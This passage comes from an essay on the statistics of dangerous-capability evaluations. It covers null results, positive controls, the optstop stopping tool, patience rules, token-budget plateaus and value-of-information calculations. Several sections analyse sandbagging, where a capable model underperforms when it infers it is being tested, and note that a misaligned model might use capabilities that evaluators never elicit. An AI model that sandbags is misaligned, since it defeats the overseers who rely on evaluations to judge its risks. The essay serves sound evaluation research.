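Clustering causes a milder version of the problem. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near copies. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With 25 prompts per cluster and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly.

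A published figure can leave it unclear whether the unit is a prompt or a response. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. The five responses to a prompt were clearly not independent, because in one of the four cases about half of the responses went wrong.

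### Positive controls

A hundred failures mean very little if the procedure would also have failed on a capable model. An evaluator can check this by running exactly the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The share of campaigns that succeed on the control estimates the detection probability, d, here for a whole campaign. Kaur argues that a null result can't be weighed at all without this number. Kaur also says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their procedure works on them.

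She also needs to know how often the procedure appears to succeed on a model that lacks the capability, for example because the model found a leaked answer. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds on 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones, so a single failure cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds on 85% of incapable models, even five failures provide slightly less evidence than the single failure in the first case. A high success rate on the control is therefore necessary but not enough.

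The control needs enough trials as well. If ten campaigns on the control all succeed, the reasoning behind the rule of three applies in reverse, and the evaluator can be 95% confident only that d is at least 74%. Her procedure could still miss one capable model in four.

Sandbagging weakens the control further. The control is normally a cooperative model, so its success rate shows how well the procedure works on a model that isn't hiding anything. A target that underperforms whenever it infers it is being tested would be much harder to elicit. The measured d is then too high, and the evaluator gives her null result too much weight.

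More campaigns don't repair this. Suppose that a capable model has a probability s of sandbagging throughout the evaluation. The chance that n campaigns all miss its capability is

s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 90% and s is 20%. One campaign then misses the capability 28% of the time, two miss it 20.8% of the time, and three miss it 20.1% of the time. If sandbagging were impossible, three campaigns would miss it only 0.1% of the time. Repetition can never bring the chance of a miss below 20%, because every campaign depends on the same decision by the model. Kaur argues more generally that a single policy of this kind limits how much all the results together can reveal.

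The evaluator could use a control model that hides its ability, such as the password-locked models that METR recommends. This would test whether the procedure defeats one known form of hiding, but a model that sandbags for its own reasons might hide its ability differently.

### Stopping once the score is precise

Evaluators can also make too many runs. If a model solves a task nine times out of nine, a tenth run adds almost no information. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that determines during an evaluation when to stop repeating a task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the tool, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the technical details.

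After each batch of runs, optstop calculates a credible interval, which is a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability, 97% by default, given the results so far and a prior. It does this for each task, and also for a group of tasks, such as all of one model's results on one benchmark. The model for the group lets results on some tasks inform the estimates for others, while allowing for some tasks being harder. Sampling stops under either of two rules:

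- Precision: the interval is narrower than a width that the evaluator chose, such as 5 percentage points.
- Stabilisation: the interval has stopped getting narrower. The tool fits a straight line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero.

If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its full planned length.

The precision rule is risky for rare capabilities. After a long string of failures, the interval narrows quickly around zero, and sampling could stop just before a success that would change the conclusion. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, which effectively turns a 5-point threshold into a 1-point threshold. It also requires a slope five times flatter. By the rule of three, the stricter threshold takes roughly 300 straight failures to meet instead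 of 60, although optstop's own statistical model will not give exactly those numbers.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, a 0–10 rating, and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had up to 2,000 planned runs, with about 200 tasks repeated ten times each. Pilditch completed all the runs while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, then compared the shortened evaluation with the complete one. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs. The average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest change was 0.022.

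These results are good evidence that optstop saves money when a model's score is moderate. They don't show how well it works for null results, because the lowest success rate was about 5% and the low-rate safeguard never switched on.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, sampling stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, sampling continued to 910 runs and the estimate was 0.8%. At a true rate of 0.65%, someone looking for a single success would find none in 120 independent runs 46% of the time, and none in 910 runs about 0.3% of the time.

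That test applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, but the released default is 1%. If optstop checks the same early estimate of 2.7% against its default threshold, the safeguard might not switch on, and sampling could stop at 120 runs after all. An evaluator who expects rare successes would benefit from raising the threshold.

Other details also limit what she can conclude about success rates near zero. To keep the calculation stable, the group model for pass-or-fail scores does not let any task's success rate go below 0.25%, so it can't support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. The tool treats repeated runs of a task as interchangeable, and Pilditch acknowledges that this overstates the amount of independent information. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch's separate test of the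 stabilisation rule used a slope setting 100 times looser than the default so that the rule would take effect. At the default setting, the rule would not have stopped any of the nine main tests, and its precise behaviour there has not been measured.

The most expensive evaluations may have few runs to cut. Ten attempts at a simulated network attack are already too few, and optstop is most useful for large benchmarks with many repetitions. The money it saves on those benchmarks could pay for work on a different set-up.

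### The set-up that nobody ran

None of these methods can find a better set-up. The rule of three, the likelihood ratio and optstop all describe the results of repeating a set-up the evaluator has already built. Positive controls check whether a whole procedure can find a capability, but only in a model already known to have it. Kaur similarly argues that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for another unless the evaluator can show that the two sets are related.

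The token budget is part of the set-up, and AISI warns that evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. No model in its tests finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who ran Claude Mythos Preview on it 299 times with 10 million tokens each would therefore very probably see 299 failures, and could correctly report a success rate below 1% for that set-up. Nine runs with 100 million tokens each would use less than a third as many tokens in total and, at the 30% success rate that AISI observed, would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

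## Does a plateau in the best score justify stopping?

Once an evaluator has run a set-up often enough, she can learn more only by trying others. She usually tracks the best score any set-up has reached. If that score hasn't improved for several rounds, she may conclude that the model can't do much better. A patience rule automates this judgment by ending the search after a fixed number of rounds without improvement.

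### The patience rule

Before the search starts, the evaluator chooses a patience k and a margin. She stops after k consecutive rounds in which the best score has not risen by more than the margin and reports the best score she found.

Suppose an evaluator chooses a patience of 5 and a margin of 2 percentage points, and the first nine rounds score 10%, 18%, 17%, 24%, 22%, 25%, 19%, 24% and 23%. The 24% in round 4 is the last gain larger than the margin. The 25% in round 6 improves on it by only 1 point, so it doesn't count, and the search ends after round 9, the fifth round in a row without a large enough gain.

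She has to keep measuring gains from 24%, even though she will report 25%. If she raised the reference after every small improvement, a climb of 1.5 points a round would never count as a gain, and she would stop after five rounds even though the score had risen by 7.5 points.

The rule comes from neural network training. After each pass through the training data, called an epoch, the trainer measures the network's error on examples held back from training. This error usually falls at first, then rises as the network starts to fit quirks of its training examples. In the modern version, described in *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), training ends when the held-out score has not improved for a fixed number of epochs, and the trainer keeps the network that scored best.

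*Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) compared 14 stopping criteria at a time when most researchers chose theirs ad hoc. One was an ancestor of the patience rule. It ended training once the error had risen at several successive checks, comparing each check with the one before it, whereas a patience rule compares each score with the best so far.

The rule is simple to apply because the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how many good ideas remain or how likely the next one is to work. An outsider can also check her log to confirm that she followed it. Similar rules work fairly well for deciding when to stop training neural networks. In *Early Stopping*, Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria across 1,296 training runs. Stopping after two successive rises in validation error matched the best criterion in 59% of runs, and waiting for eight rises did so in 76%. The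 resulting networks had only 5.5% and 1.0% more error on new data, respectively, than the best criterion's. Slower criteria improved results by about 4% on average but took about four times as long, so Prechelt recommended fast ones unless a small improvement was worth a lot of extra time.

That advice assumes that stopping early loses little. Prechelt noticed that the error curves had little in common except that later low points were never hugely better than the first. An evaluator can't assume this about elicitation, where the next set-up might take a model from failing an attack to completing it. A trainer also has a reason to expect no further improvement, because networks start to overfit, whereas trying more set-ups doesn't make a model less capable. Even in training, early stopping doesn't always help much. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that it is crucial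 when the labels are noisy but tends to add little when they are clean and the classes truly separable.

### How often patience runs out too soon

In an invented case, each round has a 10% chance of a real gain, meaning an improvement that exceeds the margin and comes from a better set-up rather than luck. The chance that five rounds in a row fail is 0.9^5, or 59%. An evaluator with a patience of 5, who stops after five rounds without a gain, therefore stops too soon more often than not. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs a patience of 29.

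| Chance of a real gain per round | Patience of 5 stops too soon | Patience of 10 stops too soon | Patience needed for less than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the chance of a gain, which is the rule of three applied to rounds instead of runs. A patience of 5 keeps the error below 5% only if every round has at least a 45% chance of a real gain, and few evaluators who had already tried their best ideas would claim a chance that high.

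The error compounds when the model needs several gains to reach the threshold capability. Suppose it needs three in sequence, each with the same 10% chance per round. With a patience of 5, the search finds all three only about 7% of the time. With a patience of 29, it finds them about 86% of the time, and the evaluator needs a patience of 39 to reach 95%.

Waiting for five fruitless rounds before stopping would cost the hypothetical evaluator $250,000 at the assumed $50,000 a round, and waiting for 29 would cost $1.45 million. Her chance of a gain also probably falls as her best ideas run out, so a patience that was long enough early on may be too short later. All these error rates assume that there is still something to find, which a long fruitless run makes less likely.

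### Flat runs that happen by chance

The best score can stay flat for a long time even when no round is worse than any other. Suppose that the rounds are independent, that their scores all come from the same distribution, and that no two are equal. The evaluator has made m rounds and now makes k more. The highest of the m + k scores is equally likely to have come from any round, so the chance that it came from one of the first m is

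m / (m + k)

If rounds are independent and their scores come from the same distribution, the probability that the next k rounds after the first n bring no new best is n/(n + k). A flat run of 5 therefore has a probability of two thirds after 10 rounds and 80% after 20. This holds for any distribution of scores, except that ties make flat runs more likely. After 10 rounds, an evaluator would need more than 190 further rounds without a new best before the probability of such a run fell below 5%.

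A patience of 5, applied from the start, ends such a search by round 10 about 65% of the time and by round 15 about 93% of the time, so the evaluator would almost always report a plateau. Yet if she continued from round 10 to round 100, she would have a 90% chance of beating her best score from the first 10 rounds.

The formula also explains why searches seem to slow down. When k equals m, the probability is one half, so doubling the length of a search always gives a 50% chance of a new best, whether the search grows from 5 rounds to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. New bests therefore become rarer per round, though their rate per doubling stays the same. Statisticians have studied this pattern since K. N. Chandler introduced the theory of record values in 1952.

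Real rounds are rarely equally good. If an evaluator learns from her failures, her attempts improve, and a flat run is then more informative than the formula implies. If she started with her best ideas, she should expect flat runs more often than it predicts. The formula also gives the chance of any improvement, including one too small to change a decision. Where set-ups differ little, the next best score might be only a tenth of a point higher.

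Luck can also hide a real gain. Suppose the evaluator tests ten set-ups with ten runs each, and all have a true success rate of 30%. There is an 80% chance that at least one scores 50% or more. If her best score is now 50% and she finds a set-up with a true rate of 40%, it will beat that score in ten runs only 17% of the time. The rest of the time, she would see a plateau despite a real 10-point improvement. She can avoid this by rerunning the best set-up with fresh seeds and using only the new score as her reference.

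### Plateaus that vanished at larger budgets

The token budget is the easiest part of a set-up to vary, so it offers the best evidence on whether plateaus last. Until late 2025, evaluators had reason to trust plateaus. AISI explains that a larger budget rarely changed results on hacking tasks because many models lost track of where they were, recovered badly from mistakes, or struggled to plan over long stretches.

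In March 2026 AISI published tests it ran with the security company Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens a run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The older models gained less from the higher budgets, while the newer ones made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as evaluators typically allowed. AISI's runs at the larger budgets cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and that its plateaus could shift with more data.

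In AISI's tests, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve through those two points, going from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds about 5 points, while going from 48 million to 50 million adds about 0.3. An evaluator who raised the budget by 2 million tokens at a time would see a plateau, even though each doubling would still add about 5 points.

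McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended this work in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026) to seven benchmarks and to models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They counted a model as still improving if, over the last doubling of the token budget, its score rose at a rate of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On five of the benchmarks, they ran every model both with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct.

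| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain between the two | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none of 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly the newer ones |
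| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 3 of 6 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | not given | 50 million | not given | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | not given | 100 million | not given | 3 of 5 |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept gaining towards 10 million tokens. An evaluator who had set her budget where GPT-5 stopped improving would have underrated the later models. Time-horizon estimates also depend on the budget. AISI estimated that the longest hacking task one recent model could complete 80% of the time was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million.

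A small gain can reflect a small increase in budget rather than a plateau. On TerminalBench, the average gain was 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only about a third. That is about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, not far below FrontierMath's 11.7. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives about 1 point, so that curve was close to flat.

One or two runs can decide whether a model falls above or below the threshold. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, with five runs per problem in each condition, so a single success in the last doubling would add 1.7 points to the score and raise the measured slope to more than 5 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat their definition as a descriptive convention. Their finding that all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks shows little more than that each model had at least two late successes among 355 runs.

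The test procedure caused some of the plateau. To avoid repetition, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged that three or more submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer, which is a patience rule with a patience of about three. On HealthBench, this rule ended all the runs without feedback, and fewer than 1% of the runs with feedback used up their budget. The curve was flat up to 10 million tokens partly because almost no run got that far. McFadyen and colleagues interpret the repetition as a sign that models settle on an answer after a few distinct attempts. That may well be right, but the runs can't show what the remaining tokens would have achieved.

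METR's researchers nearly misread a curve in the same way. joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that they expected agents to plateau quickly on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. The first graph seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts per task, but the line kept rising as METR collected more data. The score from a single long attempt usually plateaued, even on a logarithmic time axis, but the best score from many short attempts did not. An agent could use the many-attempts strategy itself because RE-Bench lets it see its scores as it works.

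Some plateaus may be real. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But the experiments used budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, and the model hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. AISI found that some of its own tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens, so a curve that is flat up to 5 million can't rule out success with a larger budget.

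*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a similar problem with a cheaper method, which uses a finished run to work out what the result would have been under a lower budget. The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no gain from extra budget on Cybench, but its original run had a low spending cap, so there was little high-budget work to replay. More spending does not always help. On a benchmark of defensive security, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score with less money and fewer tokens than some other runs. An evaluator has to test a wide enough range of budgets to find out whether more spending helps.

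### Plateaus that belong to one method

A score that has stopped improving with longer runs may still improve with more runs. HealthBench scores barely rose with longer runs, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten shorter runs, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. This overstates what a user would get, because somebody has to recognise the good answer among the ten. But it is a large gain on the one benchmark where every model's score had levelled off within the usual budget.

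Changing the scaffold can matter as much. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same general-assistant questions in three scaffolds: a plain loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting, a version that writes a plan first, and a version that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed between the best and worst scaffold by 28 points if runs spoiled by a software defect are excluded, and by 14 points if they count as wrong answers. The plain scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only about 6 points.

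An evaluator who used only Opus 4.7's worst scaffold could have refined the scaffold's prompts for many rounds and seen a convincing plateau well below what the model could do. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. But among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from structure on the harder questions. So even a strong model's score may rise again after its first plateau.

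In June 2026, researchers found that agents themselves conclude too early that they have reached a plateau. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a second model to compose poems that would please a judge. The agent could learn the judge's taste only from a limited number of ratings. Two simple changes together roughly doubled its score at every budget they tried. They told the agent that high scores were possible and gave it general advice on how to search. They also used a scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh copy each time it submitted an answer, passing on its notes and files.

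Another scaffold told the agent to keep working whenever it submitted. In 13 of 15 such runs with 10,000 ratings available, the agent eventually wrote that it had exhausted its options or reached a plateau, and stopped using ratings. On average, more than half of the ratings remained. The fresh-copy scaffold scored higher on the same task, so the agent had reached the limit of its approach, not of the model's ability.

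Several other ideas failed in the same experiments, including a manager agent that assigned work to others and a long prompt urging the agent to try hard. A patience rule could have led an evaluator who tried those ideas next to stop before she found the changes that worked. The poem task is artificial, so the result doesn't show that simple changes would double scores on dangerous tasks, but it does show that a plateau can reflect the order in which someone tries ideas.

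### Making a plateau more informative

An evaluator can use the length of a task to judge whether her token budget is large enough. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time the task takes a skilled person. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. The estimate is rough and covers only hacking and software engineering, but it gives her a reason to distrust a curve that is flat up to a few million tokens on a 20-hour task. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing. McFadyen and colleagues measure reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so one lucky success doesn't count as progress.

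If an evaluator counts effort in doublings instead of rounds, an ordinary slowdown won't end the search. She might stop only if the best score rises by less than a fixed margin while the budget or the number of rounds quadruples. This is still a fairly weak test, because if all rounds are equally good, quadrupling their number brings no new best score a quarter of the time. She would need other reasons to believe the plateau. She should choose the margin before seeing the scores, because afterward she could always find one that makes them look flat. The margin should be larger than the chance variation between repeated measurements, and small compared with the distance to the threshold capability.

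The choice of score to watch also matters. Apicella and colleagues trained networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, using a held-out score either to choose the best network after a training run of fixed length or to decide when to end the run as well. Using the final target, such as accuracy, as the score often worked at least as well as the alternatives when the run length was fixed, but it could do worse when the score also decided when to stop. No score was best throughout. A measure that ranks set-ups well may therefore be a poor signal for stopping. On a simulated attack, for instance, the completion rate can stay at zero through ten rounds while the average number of steps completed rises from 8 to 20. A patience rule would end the search if it tracked completions but continue if it tracked steps.

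Whether a plateau shows that the model is near its limit depends more on the variety of the rounds than on their number. Five rewordings of a prompt will probably all fail for the same reason. A score that stays flat across new prompts, a different scaffold, fine-tuning and a larger budget is stronger evidence of a limit. METR's exit condition similarly depends on which causes of failure the evaluator has addressed, not on how many rounds have passed. With enough rounds, an evaluator could also fit a saturation curve to the results, as software testers do, to estimate how much remains to be found.

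Even a varied search is limited to the methods its designers think of. Repeating it doesn't help, just as repetition doesn't help with a model that sandbags throughout. If a team has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of never thinking of the one method that would work, and a second team has the same chance and independent ideas, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Teams that have read the same papers and start from the same scaffolds are not independent, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

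## What is one more round of elicitation worth?

When a score has stopped rising, another round of elicitation will probably fail too, but it may still be worth running. The evaluator has to compare the cost of the round with how much the result is likely to improve her decision. Even a 1% chance of success can justify a round if success would prevent a disaster, whereas a round with a 50% chance isn't worth running if nobody would act on the result.

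### Information and decisions

Decision theorists call that improvement the value of information. It is the average payoff of choosing after seeing the evidence, minus the average payoff of choosing now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the idea in the 1960s, beginning with their textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The difference is called the value of perfect information if the evidence would settle the question for certain, and the value of sample information if the evidence could mislead, as a survey or a round of elicitation can. A decision maker can calculate either one before collecting any evidence, by working out what she would do after each possible result and weighting each payoff by the probability of that result.

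In a 1966 article reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), the engineer Ronald Howard applied this to a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, which earns an average profit of 27/96. Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal one of the unknown numbers before it bids. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to the average profit, while learning the competitors' lowest bid would add 27/96. The competitors' bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost but 27 times as valuable to know, because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract.

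No real experiment about the same unknown can be worth more than the clairvoyant's fee. Information that would leave the decision unchanged is worth nothing, so the developer in the first section, which had already settled on stronger safeguards, was right not to pay for a seventh set-up.

Howard allowed for a clairvoyant who is sometimes wrong through chance, incompetence or dishonesty. Elicitation can be wrong for the same reasons, since a good set-up can have an unlucky series of runs, the scaffold may be poorly built, and the model may be sandbagging.

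### Solving the invented example

The hypothetical evaluator from the first section has a prior (p0) of 10%, a detection probability (d) of 30%, a cost per round (c) of $50,000 and an avoidable loss (L) of $50 million. If she doesn't find the capability, the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

Perfect information would be worth 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, to her, so no elicitation programme can be worth more. If the model has the capability, one round has a 30% chance of finding it, so the first round is worth $1.5 million, 30 times its cost.

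Suppose the first round fails. The capability is now less likely to be there, and after k failed rounds the probability is

p0(1 − d)^k / [p0(1 − d)^k + 1 − p0]

The numerator is the probability that the model has the capability and every round missed it. The denominator adds the probability that the model lacks it, in which case every round would fail. The next round is worth this fraction times d times L, and she stops when that value falls below c.

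| Failed rounds so far | Chance that the capability is there | Value of the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $1,500,000 |
| 1 | 7.2% | $1,082,000 |
| 2 | 5.2% | $774,000 |
| 4 | 2.6% | $390,000 |
| 6 | 1.3% | $194,000 |
| 8 | 0.6% | $95,000 |
| 9 | 0.4% | $67,000 |
| 10 | 0.3% | $47,000 |

She stops after ten failures, because the eleventh round would cost $50,000 and be worth only $47,000. The $500,000 she has already spent doesn't affect the decision, because she can't recover it. There is still a 0.3% chance that she has missed the capability. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the search, this plan costs about $466,000 and reduces the expected loss from $5 million to about $141,000.

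She accepts the remaining risk because removing more of it would cost more than it is worth. A round breaks even when that risk is c / (dL), which is 0.33% with her numbers. This threshold doesn't depend on her prior. She would have needed 16 failed rounds if she had started at 50% and 4 if she had started at 1%, but she would have stopped at roughly the same belief either way. If her prior were below 0.33%, she shouldn't run even one round.

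This makes disagreement about the prior less damaging than it looks. Informed people are unlikely to be much further apart than two colleagues who put it at 1% and 50%, and those colleagues' plans differ by 12 rounds, or $600,000. That is a lot for a small team but little compared with a $50 million loss. How changes in L, or doubt about d, affect the plan is a larger question that needs separate treatment.

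### Why looking one round ahead is enough

The evaluator compared stopping now with running exactly one more round and then stopping. This one-stage look-ahead rule can make her stop too early, because a round that isn't worth running alone might be worth running as part of a series.

In 1961 the mathematicians Chow and Robbins identified a class of problems, the monotone case, where this doesn't happen. A problem is monotone if, once the look-ahead comparison favours stopping, it still favours stopping at every later stage, whatever the decision maker observes. The evaluator's problem is monotone because a success ends the search, and each failure lowers the chance that the capability is there, which lowers the value of the next round. Once a round is worth less than $50,000, every later round is worth even less.

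The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that the look-ahead rule is then optimal, by working backwards from the last possible round. Suppose she can run at most 20 rounds. After 19 failures only one round is left, so she only has to compare running it with stopping, and stopping is better. After 18 failures she knows she would stop if the next round failed, so she again has only one round to consider, and she stops. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage back to the tenth failure.

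Without a fixed limit on the number of rounds, the proof needs a further condition. The chapter gives an artificial example in which a player receives 1/(n + 1) for stopping after n steps and 2 for never stopping. Each step lowers the payoff for stopping, so a player who looks only one step ahead stops at once and gets 1 instead of 2. One sufficient condition is that the payoff is a bounded amount minus a total cost that never falls. The evaluator's payoff meets this condition, because at most $50 million is at stake and every round adds $50,000 to the total cost.

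The chapter also solves a proofreading problem with almost the same form. Each reading has a fixed cost, each surviving misprint has another, and each reading catches any remaining misprint with the same probability. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of rare events), the best number of readings can be set before the first one begins. With an average of 0.1 misprints, a 30% chance of catching each, and the evaluator's costs, the answer is again ten. The evaluator can also set her number in advance, because she reaches an eleventh round only after ten failures. She can write "ten rounds" in the test plan on the first day, and an outsider can check that she did them.

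Real elicitation is often not monotone. One reason is that some work pays off only when it is complete. Suppose fine-tuning requires two rounds of building training data, which can't reveal anything, and a third round that would reveal the capability 60% of the time if the model has it. An evaluator who looks only one round ahead would never begin. Yet if there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability, the three rounds together are worth $3 million and cost $150,000. She can avoid the mistake by treating the whole project as one round.

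The other reason is that a failed round can make the capability seem more likely, whereas in the example every failure makes it less likely. If a set-up gets the model to step 30 of a 32-step simulated attack for the first time, the round has still failed, but the evaluator should probably think the capability more likely than before. The next round is then worth more than it was, though she may already have decided to stop by then.

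The look-ahead rule is still useful in such cases, because it can be wrong only when it advises stopping. If one more round is worth its cost, continuing is right whatever happens later. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* therefore suggests looking one stage ahead until the rule advises stopping, then two stages ahead, and so on. After her ten failures, two more rounds would together be worth about $80,000 and cost about $100,000, so she would still stop.

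### Capabilities that no round can reach

The calculation assumes that enough rounds will eventually turn up any capability the model has. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they are eliciting a capability as well as possible. They cite the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from another project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several attempts. More rounds with the old approach would probably have found little, so an evaluator using it could have calculated, correctly on her own assumptions, that the next round wasn't worth the money.

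Somebody did find that scaffold, but other capabilities may be harder to elicit. Fine-tuning, which is often the best remedy for sandbagging, requires examples of the task done well. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has such examples for abilities beyond human skill, such as finding types of security flaw that no person has identified.

Earlier, s was the chance that a capable model sandbags throughout. Here it also includes the chance that the capability needs a method nobody has thought of. If s is 20%, the 10% prior that the model has the capability splits into 2% for a capability that elicitation can't reach and 8% for one it can.

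| | Every capability within reach | One in five out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first round | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Failures before she stops | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the eleventh round | $47,000 | $37,000 |
| Chance that the capability is there after ten failures | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Expected loss that remains | $156,000 | $1.2 million |

She stops at the same point in both cases, but in the second the remaining risk is almost eight times as large. Further rounds hardly reduce it. Even after a thousand failures the risk would still be about 2.2%, and the value of another round would be practically zero.

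She also cannot tell from her own results which of the two cases she is in. Ten straight failures have a probability of 90% if every capability is within reach and 92% if one in five is not, so they are almost no evidence either way. She has to get the value of s from another source, such as a record of how often other teams later found what a first team had missed. METR proposed collecting similar data when it suggested that a second team try to beat the first team's score.

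Even when another round isn't worth it, the calculation supports the conclusion that the risk is small only if s is near zero. If s is 20%, perfect information would still be worth $1.2 million to her after ten failures. This is a reason to fund research into new methods, which could elicit some of the hidden capabilities, while refusing to pay for more rounds with existing methods.

How much s matters depends on whether the threat is misuse by people or the model acting for itself. An attacker can't use a capability until someone finds out how to elicit it, but a misaligned model might use it before then, so all of s counts toward the risk from the model.

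### Detection rates on a scale of danger

The example treats the capability as simply present or absent, with the same d for every capable model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, instead put danger on a continuous scale. They assume evaluators can rank tests by the severity of the danger each one detects. The sensitivity rate r(y) is the rate at which the tests detect that a model can reach danger level y. Evaluators report the highest level that any test has detected, which can't exceed the model's true level because the paper assumes no false positives.

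If the true level is y_t, the probability that the tests detect nothing above a lower level y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

This gives the chance of missing a model that has crossed a threshold. If y is the threshold, a miss is less likely the further the model has gone past it and the more sensitive the tests are over that distance. When the rate is a constant r, the chance of a miss is exp(−r × distance past the threshold).

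Bova and colleagues worked through several cases on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising one level per time step. In one pair of cases, one test suite had a constant sensitivity four times that of the other.

- The more sensitive suite detected the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps and the less sensitive one after 1.5, counting only crossings that were detected at all. The weaker suite missed the crossing entirely a little under 10% of the time.
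- When sensitivity dropped sharply above level 6, as it might if evaluators had no money for harder tests, the weaker suite missed the crossing about 40% of the time and the stronger one about 10%.
- When they moved the threshold above the point where sensitivity dropped, both suites missed it more than 80% of the time.

The evaluator's d therefore depends on how far the model is past the threshold. A constant rate of 0.5 reproduces the results that Bova and colleagues report for the weaker suite. At that rate, the tests miss a model one level past the threshold 61% of the time and a model five levels past it 8% of the time. A d of 30% would describe a model about 0.7 levels past the threshold. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence that a model is not far past the threshold, but weaker evidence that it has not just crossed it, which is the case a developer should expect if each model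 it releases is only slightly better than the last.

The two approaches are consistent in one respect, because if tests are independent, their sensitivity rates add, so their chances of missing multiply, just as (1 − d) does over repeated rounds.

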